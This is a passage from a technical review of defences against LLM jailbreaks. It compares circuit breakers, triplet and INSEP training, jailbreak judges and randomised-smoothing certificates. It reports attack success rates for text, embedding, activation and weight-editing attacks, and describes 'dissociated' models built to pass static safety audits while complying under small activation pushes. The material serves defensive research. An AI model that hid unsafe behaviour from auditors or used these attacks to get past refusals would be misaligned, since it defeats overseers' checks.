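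4. Update the adapter to reduce that separability. Three further loss terms preserve the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, its answers to benign ones, and its refusals when the reply has been forced to start with agreement.

A model that treats two kinds of prompt differently has to represent them differently, and INSEP removes the difference only where the attacker looks for it. At layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the squared distance between the class averages from 5.06 to 0.05. The AUROC along the estimated direction fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is about chance. The best linear classifier, which accounts for the spread in every direction, still reached 0.999.

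Two groups can overlap heavily along the line connecting their averages and still be almost perfectly separable in another direction. Suppose the averages differ by 0.2 in the first of two coordinates, where each group has a standard deviation of 1.3, and by 0.1 in the second, where the standard deviation is 0.02. The squared distance between the averages is 0.05. The AUROC along the line connecting them is only 0.55, because that line mostly follows the first coordinate. Along the second coordinate, the averages are five standard deviations apart, so the groups barely overlap.

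An attacker could try removing that better direction instead. In the original model, this produced a harm score of 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.540 for ordinary abliteration. In the defended model, neither attack had much effect (0.036 and 0.032, respectively). The better direction already separated the prompts in the first layer of the original model, so it probably reflects their content rather than the decision to refuse.

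Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, using four attacks that edit the weights and one that forces the reply to begin a certain way. Average harm was 0.499 without a defence, 0.308 with circuit breakers and 0.083 with INSEP. Because a broken model also scores low on harm, they combined harm with coherence, directness, unnecessary refusals and general knowledge into one score. That score averaged 0.469 without a defence, 0.563 with circuit breakers and 0.799 with INSEP.

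They also tested whether the lower separability was responsible for the improvement. On Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary abliteration produced a harm score of 0.801 without a defence and 0.052 with INSEP. When they removed the separability term and chose the training prompts at random, the score was 0.430. So the terms that preserve behaviour accounted for about half of the improvement, and reducing separability accounted for the other half.

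On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who searched the last five token positions instead of only the final one raised the worst-case harm under INSEP to 0.328. Training INSEP on all five positions brought it back to 0.133. The researchers haven't tested attackers who optimise a new direction against the defended model.

### Models that pass audits and fail under intervention

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built what they call dissociated models to show that a model can have good test results and a clean probe reading even when its internal safety is weak. They trained each of three small aligned models to keep refusing in normal use but to comply when someone adds a fixed vector at a middle layer. The vector is only 6% as long as a typical representation there. Another loss term pushed the model's state at the end of a harmful prompt towards that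 of an openly harmful model.

They then audited each model in two ways. Static audits only observe the model's answers and internal representations. Interventions change its activations or weights to see how easily it stops refusing. In the table, each cell shows the original model's result first and the dissociated model's second.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
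| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Gap between probe scores | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.997, 0.995 | 0.989, 0.988 |
| Success of an attack on activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Fine-tuning steps to 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 17, 5 | 25, 5 |

The static tests in the first two rows did not reveal this weakness. The attack on activations had the same size limit as the fixed vector but had to find its own direction, and random changes of that size rarely worked. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what static audits certify and what interventions reveal. They also measured how much safety a model loses relative to the size of a push on its activations. At the layer they had targeted, this ratio was 2.5 to 3.1 times as high in the dissociated models as in the originals.

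The probe in this study used representations of the answer text to distinguish refusals from compliant answers. It didn't measure the distance between harmful and benign prompts, so the study doesn't directly test the Bhattacharyya distance. An auditor looking at the end of the prompt might have noticed something, because the dissociated models' states there had moved close to those of the harmful model. But to make that comparison, the auditor would have to create a harmful version of the model by fine-tuning.

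Dissociated models are also built deliberately, and Jiang and colleagues don't suggest that ordinary training produces them. When they ran the same interventions on four released aligned models, only Qwen2.5-7B responded more to a push along the harmful direction than along a random one, complying with 16 of 60 requests compared with 8. A Llama 3 model with circuit breakers showed no weakness under any of the interventions.

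### Different attackers, different answers

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different attackers and different kinds of evidence.

| Source | What the attacker changes | Evidence about separation |
|---|---|---|
| Haldar and colleagues | Text | Correlation: wider separation, more robustness |
| *Multilingual Safety Alignment* | Text, in low-resource languages | Correlation, then training: closing the margin gap cut attack success |
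| Brugere and colleagues | Weights, or the start of the reply | Training: less separation along one direction, less harm |
| Jiang and colleagues | Activations, weights or text | Training: similar probe readings, much weaker safety |

The reason to hide the gap, as INSEP does, applies only if the attacker can edit the weights. A company that hosts its model can ignore this concern, while a developer who releases the weights has to consider both attackers who edit them and attackers who don't. The two training methods also aren't exact opposites, since INSEP leaves the classes separable overall and circuit breakers offered some protection against weight edits in the same tests.

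The evidence still conflicts on whether separation is a good safety score. In Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP reduced the distance between the class averages, measured relative to the spread in each direction, from 18.6 to 4.7. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, B is the square of this distance divided by eight, so it would fall from about 43 to 2.7. A developer relying on B would conclude that the model had become much less safe, although it had become far more resistant to abliteration. The model may also have become easier to attack through text, but none of Brugere and colleagues' five attacks was a text jailbreak.

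Jiang and colleagues ran an automated search for text that makes the model comply. It succeeded on 52% of 25 requests with the dissociated Llama model and 16% with the original, although the two models' probe readings were nearly identical. This is a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that the audit gap can matter to attackers who change only the text.

Neither approach has shown much benefit against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested a related idea by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its representations could move from those of the aligned original. Between steps 120 and 480, the distance stayed at about 35, but the harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59.

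## How have contrastively trained models fared under attack?

Models trained with these losses resist most published attacks much better than the models they started from. But none of the three defences has withstood every attack, and the measured improvement depends heavily on who ran the test and which judge scored the answers.

### The first results for circuit breakers

In 2024, Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested both on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They ran nine attacks, though they had used some ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench to choose the method's settings. HarmBench's classifier labelled the answers, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. The table gives success rates for six of the attacks before and after circuit-breaker training. GCG is an automated search over text,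 and in PAIR another language model rewords the request.

| Attack | Mistral, before and after | Llama 3, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8%, 4.9% | 12.4%, 1.2% |
| Text: GCG | 88.7%, 11.2% | 44.5%, 2.5% |
| Text: PAIR | 69.5%, 23.3% | 18.7%, 7.5% |
| Text: translation | 34.1%, 7.3% | 19.3%, 3.5% |
| Forced opening of the reply | 95.0%, 4.9% | 84.9%, 3.3% |
| Input vectors | 92.1%, 15.7% | 80.4%, 9.6% |
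| Activations | 73.7%, 6.2% | 91.2%, 8.7% |
| Average, including three more attacks | 76.7%, 9.8% | 38.1%, 3.8% |

The main alternative at the time was adversarial training. A Mistral model trained against GCG did slightly better than circuit breakers on GCG itself (7.8%) but averaged 31.7% across attacks. Its conversation score fell from 7.60 to 6.00, while the model with circuit breakers scored 7.53. Circuit breakers also cut harmful answers by 84% in a model that accepts images, when the attack was on the image, and harmful actions by more than 80% in a model that calls software functions.

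Zou and colleagues also tested a method that monitors the model's representations without changing them. A small neural network read the activations and stopped the reply when it detected harmful content. On Llama 3, this reduced the average attack success rate over five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. Monitoring alone therefore provided much of the benefit, at least against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

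The researchers limited their claims to single-turn conversations and attacks that seek harmful content. They also found that protection against a category of harm depended largely on how close that category was to those in the training data.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-evaluated both released models and reached a 100% success rate with embedding attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported the same rate against circuit breakers on HarmBench, using an adaptive attack on the prompt. The low success rates reported in 2024 therefore measured only how well the models withstood the attacks used in those evaluations, and better attacks could succeed far more often.

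### The triplet defence on Llama 3 8B

Simko and colleagues compared their triplet defence with the released circuit-breaker and Representation Bending models. Their strongest text attack, REINFORCE-GCG, made one attempt at each of 80 HarmBench requests. Their embedding attack used six configurations on each of 41 requests, for 246 runs per defence, and they kept the most harmful of the six answers to each request. The HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT judged the results.

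| Defence | Text attack, HarmBench (of 80) | Text attack, StrongREJECT (of 80) | Embedding attack, HarmBench (of 41) | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 (53%) | 32 (40%) | 41 (100%) | 37 (90%) |
| Circuit breakers | 11 (14%) | 3 (4%) | 37 (90%) | 12 (29%) |
| Representation Bending | 9 (11%) | 5 (6%) | 30 (73%) | 16 (39%) |
| Triplet defence | 0 | 0 | 27 (66%) | 5 (12%) |
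| Triplet defence with hard negatives | 3 (4%) | 2 (3%) | 31 (76%) | 2 (5%) |

The paper's introduction reports a fall from 29% to 5% for embedding attacks, scored with StrongREJECT, and from 14% to 0% for the text attack, scored with HarmBench. The starting figures are for circuit breakers, not the undefended model. The two results also come from different models, the 5% from the version with hard negatives and the 0% from the version without them. On the same embedding runs, the HarmBench judge's figures are 90% and 76%, compared with 29% and 5% under StrongREJECT.

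The strength of the evidence on text also depends on the judge. By HarmBench's count, 11 requests broke circuit breakers and none broke the triplet defence. If the two defences were equally good, a request that broke only one of them would be equally likely to break either, and the chance of all 11 breaking circuit breakers would be one in 2,048. By StrongREJECT's count, only three requests broke one defence but not the other, all three broke circuit breakers, and the chance of that is one in eight, so by this count the triplet defence's lead over circuit breakers on text could easily be luck.

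The results also depended on how the attack was configured. As scored by StrongREJECT, one configuration of the embedding attack succeeded on 20% of requests against Representation Bending and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% and 12% respectively. A researcher who tried only one of these configurations would have ranked the two defences differently depending on which one they chose. No single configuration broke circuit breakers on more than 5 of the 41 requests, but the six together broke them on 12. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more configurations and more attempts may produce high success rates against their own defence as well.

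### Why the judges disagree

The HarmBench judge gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict, while StrongREJECT gives it a score from 0 to 1. Simko and colleagues counted a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 as a success. They think the HarmBench judge tends to base its verdict on the first words of an answer, even if the rest is nonsense. Embedding attacks on these defences often produce a compliant opening followed by stuttering or gibberish. Unlike StrongREJECT, HarmBench tends to count these answers as successes. For circuit breakers under the embedding attack, the two judges' success counts differ by 25 out of 41 requests.

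A proof that the attack success rate on a model is always zero would guarantee, under HarmBench's standard, that the model never produces an answer that even starts to look like harmful help. Under StrongREJECT's, the model could start such an answer as long as the whole answer stayed below the threshold. Neither guarantee would require the model to refuse. StrongREJECT's is closer to what matters for direct harm, because an attacker can't use gibberish. But it's also more fragile, because once an attack gets past the refusal, the attacker is denied a usable answer only if the model's output breaks down.

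Judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of human readers on 596 answers. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. These figures and its overall accuracy of 90.1% imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. Such false alarms can make a defence look weaker than it is, but their rate evidently depends on the kind of answer, because the same classifier flagged none of the triplet defence's 80 answers to the text attack. Clear refusals are probably easy to judge. The other three judges, all general-purpose language models, made the opposite mistake, missing between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers.

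Other studies have found similar problems with judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges often do little better than chance on the output of attacked models, and their accuracy varies with the attack and the model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that judges agreed better with people when they assessed separate aspects of an answer, such as whether it refuses and how useful it is. The largest gap between judging methods comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, in which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models. A keyword search counted 96.0% of attacks in low-resource languages as successful, while a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions counted 2.7%.

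### Zero successes in 80 attempts

The triplet defence's best result is zero successes in 80 attempts by REINFORCE-GCG. If the attack's true success rate is p and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no success is

(1 − p)⁸⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 3.7%, so the result supports, with 95% confidence, a true rate below about 3.7%. The attack could still succeed on 37 of every 1,000 similar requests.

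That bound covers only one attack, with one attempt per request, on requests like those 80. Under the embedding attack, the same model failed on 27 of 41 requests by the HarmBench judge's count. The bound is also of little use for predicting how the model would fare against persistent attackers. In their study of jailbreak benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe answers from a model that refused at first.

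Showing that the attack success rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a single success. Simko and colleagues used only 80 requests because, they say, each REINFORCE attack takes two GPU-hours. At that rate, testing one defence against one attack with 3,000 requests would take about 6,000 GPU-hours.

The same calculation for the other headline result, 2 successes in 41, gives an upper bound of about 15%.

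### Removing parts of the triplet loss

Simko and colleagues also trained versions of their defence with parts of the loss removed. The table shows how many of the 41 requests the embedding attack succeeded on.

| Version | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with the harmful mean | 38 | 9 |
| Harmful texts drawn together, but not separated from benign ones | 32 | 3 |
| Full loss | 27 | 5 |
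| Full loss with hard negatives | 31 | 2 |

The first version resembles circuit breakers and performs about as well as they do. Drawing the harmful texts together improves both judges' counts. The next step adds the term that pushes benign and harmful representations apart, the part of the loss that most directly expresses separation. This lowers the HarmBench count by five but raises the StrongREJECT count by two. Against ordinary GCG, it lowers the success rate from 1.4% to 0%, a difference of probably one request.

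The researchers conclude that the separation term is important, citing its effect on how well the defence carries over to altered prompts. The attack results give that conclusion little support because, with 41 requests and one trained model per version, differences of this size may well be due to chance.

Hard negatives also have mixed results. Measured by StrongREJECT, they reduce the embedding attack's successes from five to two, but measured by HarmBench, they increase them from 27 to 31. They also increase the text attack's successes from zero to two or three.

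Keeping a margin, by contrast, seems to matter for usefulness. The second version is close to Representation Bending but limits how far it pushes. It kept almost all of the model's ability at school mathematics, which Representation Bending did not. It broke on 3 requests by StrongREJECT's count, compared with 16 for Representation Bending, but did slightly worse by HarmBench's count, breaking on 32 requests to Representation Bending's 30.

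### Mistral and altered prompts

The results on Mistral 7B were weaker. By HarmBench's count, the embedding attack broke the undefended model on all 41 requests, the triplet defence on 40 and circuit breakers on 35. StrongREJECT reverses the order of the two defences, with 14 for the triplet defence and 17 for circuit breakers. Simko and colleagues say their triplet method still outperforms circuit breakers on Mistral, but this is true only by StrongREJECT. They kept the settings they had used for Llama and suggest Mistral may need its own. That seems plausible, because the two models' internal vectors needn't have the same scale, so the same margins may be stricter for one model than for the other.

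Their test on translated and recapitalised prompts measured how far training had moved the altered prompts' representations, relative to the originals'. Circuit breakers did worst on random capitalisation, where the altered prompts' representations had moved 76% as far on average, compared with 92% for the triplet defence. The triplet defence did worst on Ukrainian, at 89%, compared with 80% for circuit breakers. The researchers didn't test whether the models gave harmful answers to the altered prompts. The 2024 evaluation provides some direct evidence about circuit breakers, since its translation attack succeeded 3.5% of the time on Llama and 7.3% on Mistral.

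### Outside tests in 2026

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested the released Llama 3 8B versions of all these defences. The table shows attack success rates averaged over three judges, including the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. The activation attack removes the refusal direction while the model runs, and the weight attack uses a public abliteration tool.

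| Defence | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 27.7% | 55.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.3% | 3.8% | 32.1% | 1.1% | 24.0% |
| Representation Bending | 0.0% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Triplet defence | 0.0% | 0.4% | 39.8% | 18.1% | 0.0%* |
| Triplet defence with hard negatives | 25.6% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 7.7% | 30.0%* |

\* The attack also degraded the model's writing.

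As the PAIR column shows, the triplet defence's result of zero in 80 against REINFORCE-GCG did not carry over to PAIR, which succeeded on 40% of requests without needing access to the model's weights. Representation Bending did about as badly against PAIR, although Yousefpour and colleagues had reported an average attack success rate of 3.13% for it over eight attacks on the same model. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that rewording attacks work through the meaning of the request instead of suppressing a feature in the activations. Their own defence, which plants decoy signals to mislead attackers who look for the refusal direction, did no better against PAIR, with attack success rates of 36% to 38%.

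The version with hard negatives complied with a quarter of plain harmful requests, far more than the undefended model. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which GCG never succeeded against this version. A difference in the prompt format or the released copy of the model might explain the discrepancy.

The activation attack's low success rates also depend on the attacker estimating the refusal direction only once. When the attacker re-estimated it after each removal, the success rate reached 58% against Representation Bending and 75% against circuit breakers.

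Muhamed and colleagues then trained circuit breakers and Representation Bending into five other models. Both defences stopped the activation attack completely on Yi-1.5-9B, but they raised its compliance with plain harmful requests from 27% to 50% with circuit breakers and 44% with Representation Bending. Circuit breakers had almost no effect against the activation attack on Gemma-2-9B (66.5% to 65.0%), and Representation Bending had little effect on Mistral-7B (86.3% to 81.0%). These results may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, since the researchers were proposing a rival and tried only three to five settings per model. Still, the results show that neither method can simply be copied from one model to another.

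The defences did much better against attacks made for a different model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) collected prompts that GCG had optimised against 20 open models and tried them on models with each defence. On Llama 3, the prompts succeeded 0% of the time against circuit breakers, 1.0% against Representation Bending and 0.1% against a method the paper calls CRL, which is almost certainly the triplet defence. On Mistral, the rates were between 1.0% and 1.9%, compared with about 36% without a defence. This is encouraging for hosted models, because an attacker who can't examine a company's model may have to rely on such transferred prompts.

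AnchorRep is a newer defence of the same family. It pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a different model, and it kept the success rate of transferred attacks to about 1% or less on five models. When Wertheizer and colleagues attacked the defended models directly, a rewording attack still succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama 3, compared with 50% without the defence. Embedding attacks succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests against the two models with 14 billion parameters.

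### The cost to harmless use

In Simko and colleagues' tests, Representation Bending reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75% to 49%. Some of the model's solutions began sensibly but turned into meaningless syllables partway through. Its score for written answers on TruthfulQA fell from 46% to 2%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 64% to 60%, so a developer who relied on multiple-choice tests would have missed most of the damage. Circuit breakers and both triplet versions stayed within about one point of the original model on GSM8K. Representation Bending did not harm Mistral's performance in mathematics either.

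Circuit breakers can also make models refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that they rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. In one test by other researchers, which used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. WildChat hardly tests borderline requests, because few ordinary conversations come close to a forbidden topic.

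Muhamed and colleagues found no such problem on XSTest, another set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The model with circuit breakers answered 95.6% of them, slightly more than the original model. But Zou and colleagues had included XSTest in the data they used to train the model to keep its behaviour unchanged, so a good score there doesn't show that it treats new borderline prompts well.

Counting refusals can also miss the damage entirely. Wertheizer and colleagues counted how often each defended model answered harmless prompts with garbled text.

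| Defence | Garbled answers, Llama 3 | Garbled answers, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 77.1% | 22.1% |
| Representation Bending | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| CRL (triplet defence) | 28.4% | 33.6% |

The Llama model with circuit breakers refused these prompts 48.6 percentage points less often than the original because it mostly wrote gibberish instead. Counting only refusals would have made this look like an improvement.

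The researchers appear to have trained these models themselves, and the originals may behave better. Their CRL version of Mistral lost 32 points on MMLU, while Simko and colleagues' own version lost almost nothing, so something probably went wrong in the retraining. But Simko and colleagues also warn that their models may become incoherent when they misclassify a harmless prompt as harmful, and that real-world use may require additional safeguards.

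## What kinds of guarantee hold against every attack of a given size?

Randomised smoothing can prove that no attack within a stated size changes a model's decision on a given prompt. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. For short harmful requests, the best-supported guarantees cover attacks that replace about two tokens, and researchers needed a million runs per request to compute them. Several papers claim larger guarantees, but those depend on an assumption about how attacks behave, or on a formula that doesn't follow from the proof given for it.

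### A proof from randomly hidden tokens

The simplest version hides part of the prompt. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens and an attacker may replace any 5 of them. The system gives the model copies of the request, each showing 10 tokens at random positions and hiding the other 90. A judge labels the model's response to each copy as refusal or compliance, and the system refuses the request if more than half of all possible copies lead to refusals.

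Now pick the same 10 positions in the original request and in the attacked one. If all 5 altered tokens are hidden, the two copies are identical, so the model treats them in the same way. The probability of this is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.584

The other 41.6% of copies show at least one altered token. At worst, the attack turns all of these from refusals into compliance, which lowers the refusal share by 41.6 percentage points. So if more than 91.6% (50% + 41.6%) of the copies of the original request led to refusals, a majority will still lead to refusals after any such attack.

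*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any underlying classifier. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the weights, and unlike the Lipschitz radius, it doesn't depend on how much the model's layers amplify a small change.

The drawback is that the model has to decide from fragments. If each copy shows 12 tokens, the share of copies the model must refuse rises to 98%. With 13 tokens, fewer than half of the copies avoid the altered tokens, so even a model that refuses every copy gets no certificate.

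### Sampling and abstention

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, so nobody can compute the refusal share exactly. Developers run a random sample of copies and calculate a lower confidence bound on the share, usually with the Clopper–Pearson method. If 95 of 100 sampled copies lead to refusals, the lower bound at 99% confidence is 87%, which is too low for the certificate. With 950 out of 1,000, the bound is 93%, which is enough.

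The resulting guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If each bound has 99% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong across 50 prompts could be as high as 40%.

If the vote is too close to establish which side has the majority, the system abstains, meaning it returns no decision. For example, if 520 of 1,000 copies lead to compliance, the 99% lower bound on the compliance share is about 48%, which is less than a majority. A cautious developer would treat abstention as refusal, although this would turn away some harmless requests.

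### Training a model to read fragments

Ordinary models handle fragments badly, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts with randomly hidden tokens, labelling each by whether the full prompt was safe. They hide only the user's tokens, not the system prompt or the formatting around it.

They report that the attack success rate of GCG, the automated text search, fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when each copy showed 70% of the user's tokens. They also report certificates that cover far more replaced tokens than their proof allows. The proof requires the gap between the refusal and compliance shares to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that a copy avoids every altered token. The printed theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ instead.

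In the 100-token example, 1 − 2ρ is negative, so the printed condition would certify any majority. It would certify a request with a 60% refusal share, even though the attack could reduce that share to 18.4%.

Under the proof's condition, a certificate is possible only if ρ is above one half, which puts an upper limit on the certified size at each setting. The accuracy column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

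| User tokens shown | Reported median size | Largest size the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 tokens | 3 tokens | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 tokens | 1 token | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 tokens | None | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 tokens | None | 67.9% |

The 70% setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend therefore certifies nothing. Their printed condition also doesn't support the reported 8 tokens at that setting, because it would allow at most 7 even if all 100,000 sampled copies agreed. The low attack success rates may still be real, but they come from tests against three attacks.

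The certification runs took about 450 GPU-hours. Cheng and colleagues report that the defended model responds in 1.95 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for the undefended model. They presumably measured this with far fewer copies than they used for certification.

### Certificates of about two tokens

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* certifies a safety detector instead of the model that writes the answers. One version masks each token with probability 0.1, uses one model to fill in the masked tokens, and then uses a separate language model to label the restored text as safe or unsafe.

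If the attacker replaces d tokens, a copy of the attacked prompt matches one of the original only if all d positions are masked, which has probability 0.1ᵈ. If p is the share of copies of the original prompt that the detector flags, the share under attack is at least

p − (1 − 0.1ᵈ)

For two replaced tokens, 0.1ᵈ is 0.01, so the flagged share could fall by 99 percentage points, enough to overturn any majority vote. The researchers therefore count a prompt as unsafe if the detector flags more than 0.0046% of its copies, about one in 22,000. They chose this threshold by checking it on a set of harmless prompts, which doesn't establish how often the detector would flag other harmless prompts.

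With this threshold, they certified 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The average certified size was 2.00 replaced tokens with GPT-4o as the detector and 1.82 with Llama-3-8B. A second version, which replaces tokens at random instead of masking them, averaged 2.02 with GPT-4o and 1.54 with Llama-3-8B. When the researchers recalculated results for several detectors with a 10% threshold, the average fell to zero.

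A certified size of two tokens is close to the possible maximum for such short requests. Harmful meaning often depends on a few words, and an attacker who replaces all of them no longer has a harmful request. The researchers marked the smallest such set of words in each request and estimated that a correct verdict could hold, on average, for at most 2.12 replacements. The gap between the certified size and this limit is larger for longer prompts. When they repeated each request five times, the limit rose to 14.60, but the certified size with Llama-3-8B reached only about 7.

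In a suffix setting, where the attacker can replace tokens only after the first ten, the average certified size was about 6.5 tokens with Llama-3-8B. That is still well short of the 20-token suffixes that the same researchers used in their attacks.

Each certificate required a million copies of the prompt, and the full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. Running the detector would also take a lot of computation. If it flags only one copy in 22,000, it needs about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

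### SmoothLLM's assumption about attacks

Practical systems use far fewer copies. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) typically runs at most 20, each with a few per cent of its characters changed at random. If more than half of the responses are harmful, the system returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

The method uses the fact that automatically optimised suffixes are fragile. Changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix often stops it from working. Robey and colleagues turn this into an assumption called k-instability, under which an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its suffix change. The probability a that one random copy defeats the attack then follows from counting. With N copies, the defence succeeds with probability

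P(at least N/2 of the N copies defeat the attack)

For ten copies, this is 99.4% if a is 0.8. If a is 0.3, it is only 15%, so voting is a worse defence than using a single altered copy.

The formula predicts the result only for an attack whose fragility is already known, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who finds a less fragile suffix. The certificate based on hidden tokens needs only measurements on the original request, and it covers every replacement of the stated size.

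In tests with more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1%. It only halved the success of PAIR, the rewording attack, on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also reduced performance in ordinary use. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Robey and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the defence and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* later reported an attack with full access to the model and the defence, which succeeded against SmoothLLM on 32% to 38% of requests across three models. The paper suggests that even these figures understate the weakness, because randomness can make attacks harder to find without removing them.

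### A probabilistic version

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-instability assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Attack success fell roughly exponentially as they changed more characters, but it didn't reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, their fitted curve was

0.292 · exp(−0.376k) + 0.013

so about 1.3% of attacks would still work however many characters changed.

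A weaker assumption replaces the strict one, namely that once at least k suffix characters have changed, the attack works with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05, the curve gives k = 6. In the example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and each copy has 24 characters changed. A single copy then defeats the attack with probability at least about 93%, and ten copies easily exceed the 95% target.

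This is more realistic, but ε comes from an average over known attacks, while the theorem requires it to hold for the particular suffix that the system receives. Suppose 4% of suffixes survive every random change and the rest survive none. The 4% average success rate is within the 5% limit, but no number of copies helps against the suffixes that always survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who can't adapt to the altered copies, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters.

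### Rewriting instead of random noise

Changing characters garbles the text the model receives. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead takes a vote over rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) combines the two approaches by garbling each copy of the prompt and then repairing it, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or translating.

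Their theorem guarantees that the vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ε = 0.05, this is 0.89 with 10 copies and 0.62 with 100. But the theorem takes as given the single-copy probability on the attacked prompt, which a worst-case guarantee would have to establish. Lin and colleagues connect this probability to the amount of noise by assuming that it rises by at least L for each unit of noise. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but as in CRAFT's proof, a Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that the probability rises at all.

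Paraphrases also make it hard to construct the kind of proof that hidden tokens allow, because that proof needs the probability that a random copy of the attacked prompt matches a random copy of the original. Nobody can calculate that probability when a language model writes the paraphrases.

### Attacks outside the stated size

The hidden-token proof compares two prompts position by position, so it covers replacements but not insertions or deletions, even though Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their threat model. One word inserted near the beginning can shift every later token to a new position.

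A fully rewritten request is much further outside the guarantee. If an attacker rephrases or translates a 100-token request, nearly all the tokens change, so no copy is sure to avoid the altered ones and the bound on the refusal share falls to zero. The same applies to a harmful task spread over several messages.

Each certificate also applies to only one starting prompt. It guarantees that the model's decision stays the same under attacks up to the certified size, but not that the decision is right. If the model complies with most altered copies of a harmful request, smoothing can certify the compliance. A model that refuses everything gets the largest possible certificate, so developers also need to report how their models respond to harmless prompts.

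No vote protects against an attacker who has the weights and can run the model without the vote.

### Could smoothing certify a contrastively trained encoder?

Smoothing could apply to a contrastively trained encoder because it works with any classifier. It also doesn't require the exact search for the worst input that the adversarial contrastive bound assumes. The encoder would need three additions.

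1. A decision rule, such as assigning each representation to the nearest class mean and blocking the prompt if that mean is the harmful one.
2. Training on fragments, with partly hidden copies of a harmful request as positives, so that they land on the harmful side.
3. A vote over random copies at run time, with a confidence bound and a rule for abstention.

A low contrastive loss could then contribute to a proof. If the mean classifier's average hinge loss over all partly hidden copies of one harmful request is 0.05, it is wrong on at most 5% of them and so flags at least 95%. That is above the 91.6% in the earlier example, so replacing any 5 of the 100 tokens can't change the verdict. The loss has to be low for that particular request, because a low average over the training set wouldn't be enough.

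However, training can't restore information that the copies don't contain, even if it separates full prompts widely. Suppose the harmful meaning of a 100-token request disappears when three particular tokens are hidden. A copy that shows 10 tokens has a 73% chance of hiding all three, so a detector that recognises only real harmful content can flag at most 27% of copies. For the detector to flag 91.6%, the meaning would have to survive the removal of any 20 tokens.

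For embedding attacks, developers can add Gaussian noise to the input vectors instead of hiding tokens. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of noisy copies is flagged, the majority verdict holds for every change to the vectors smaller than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

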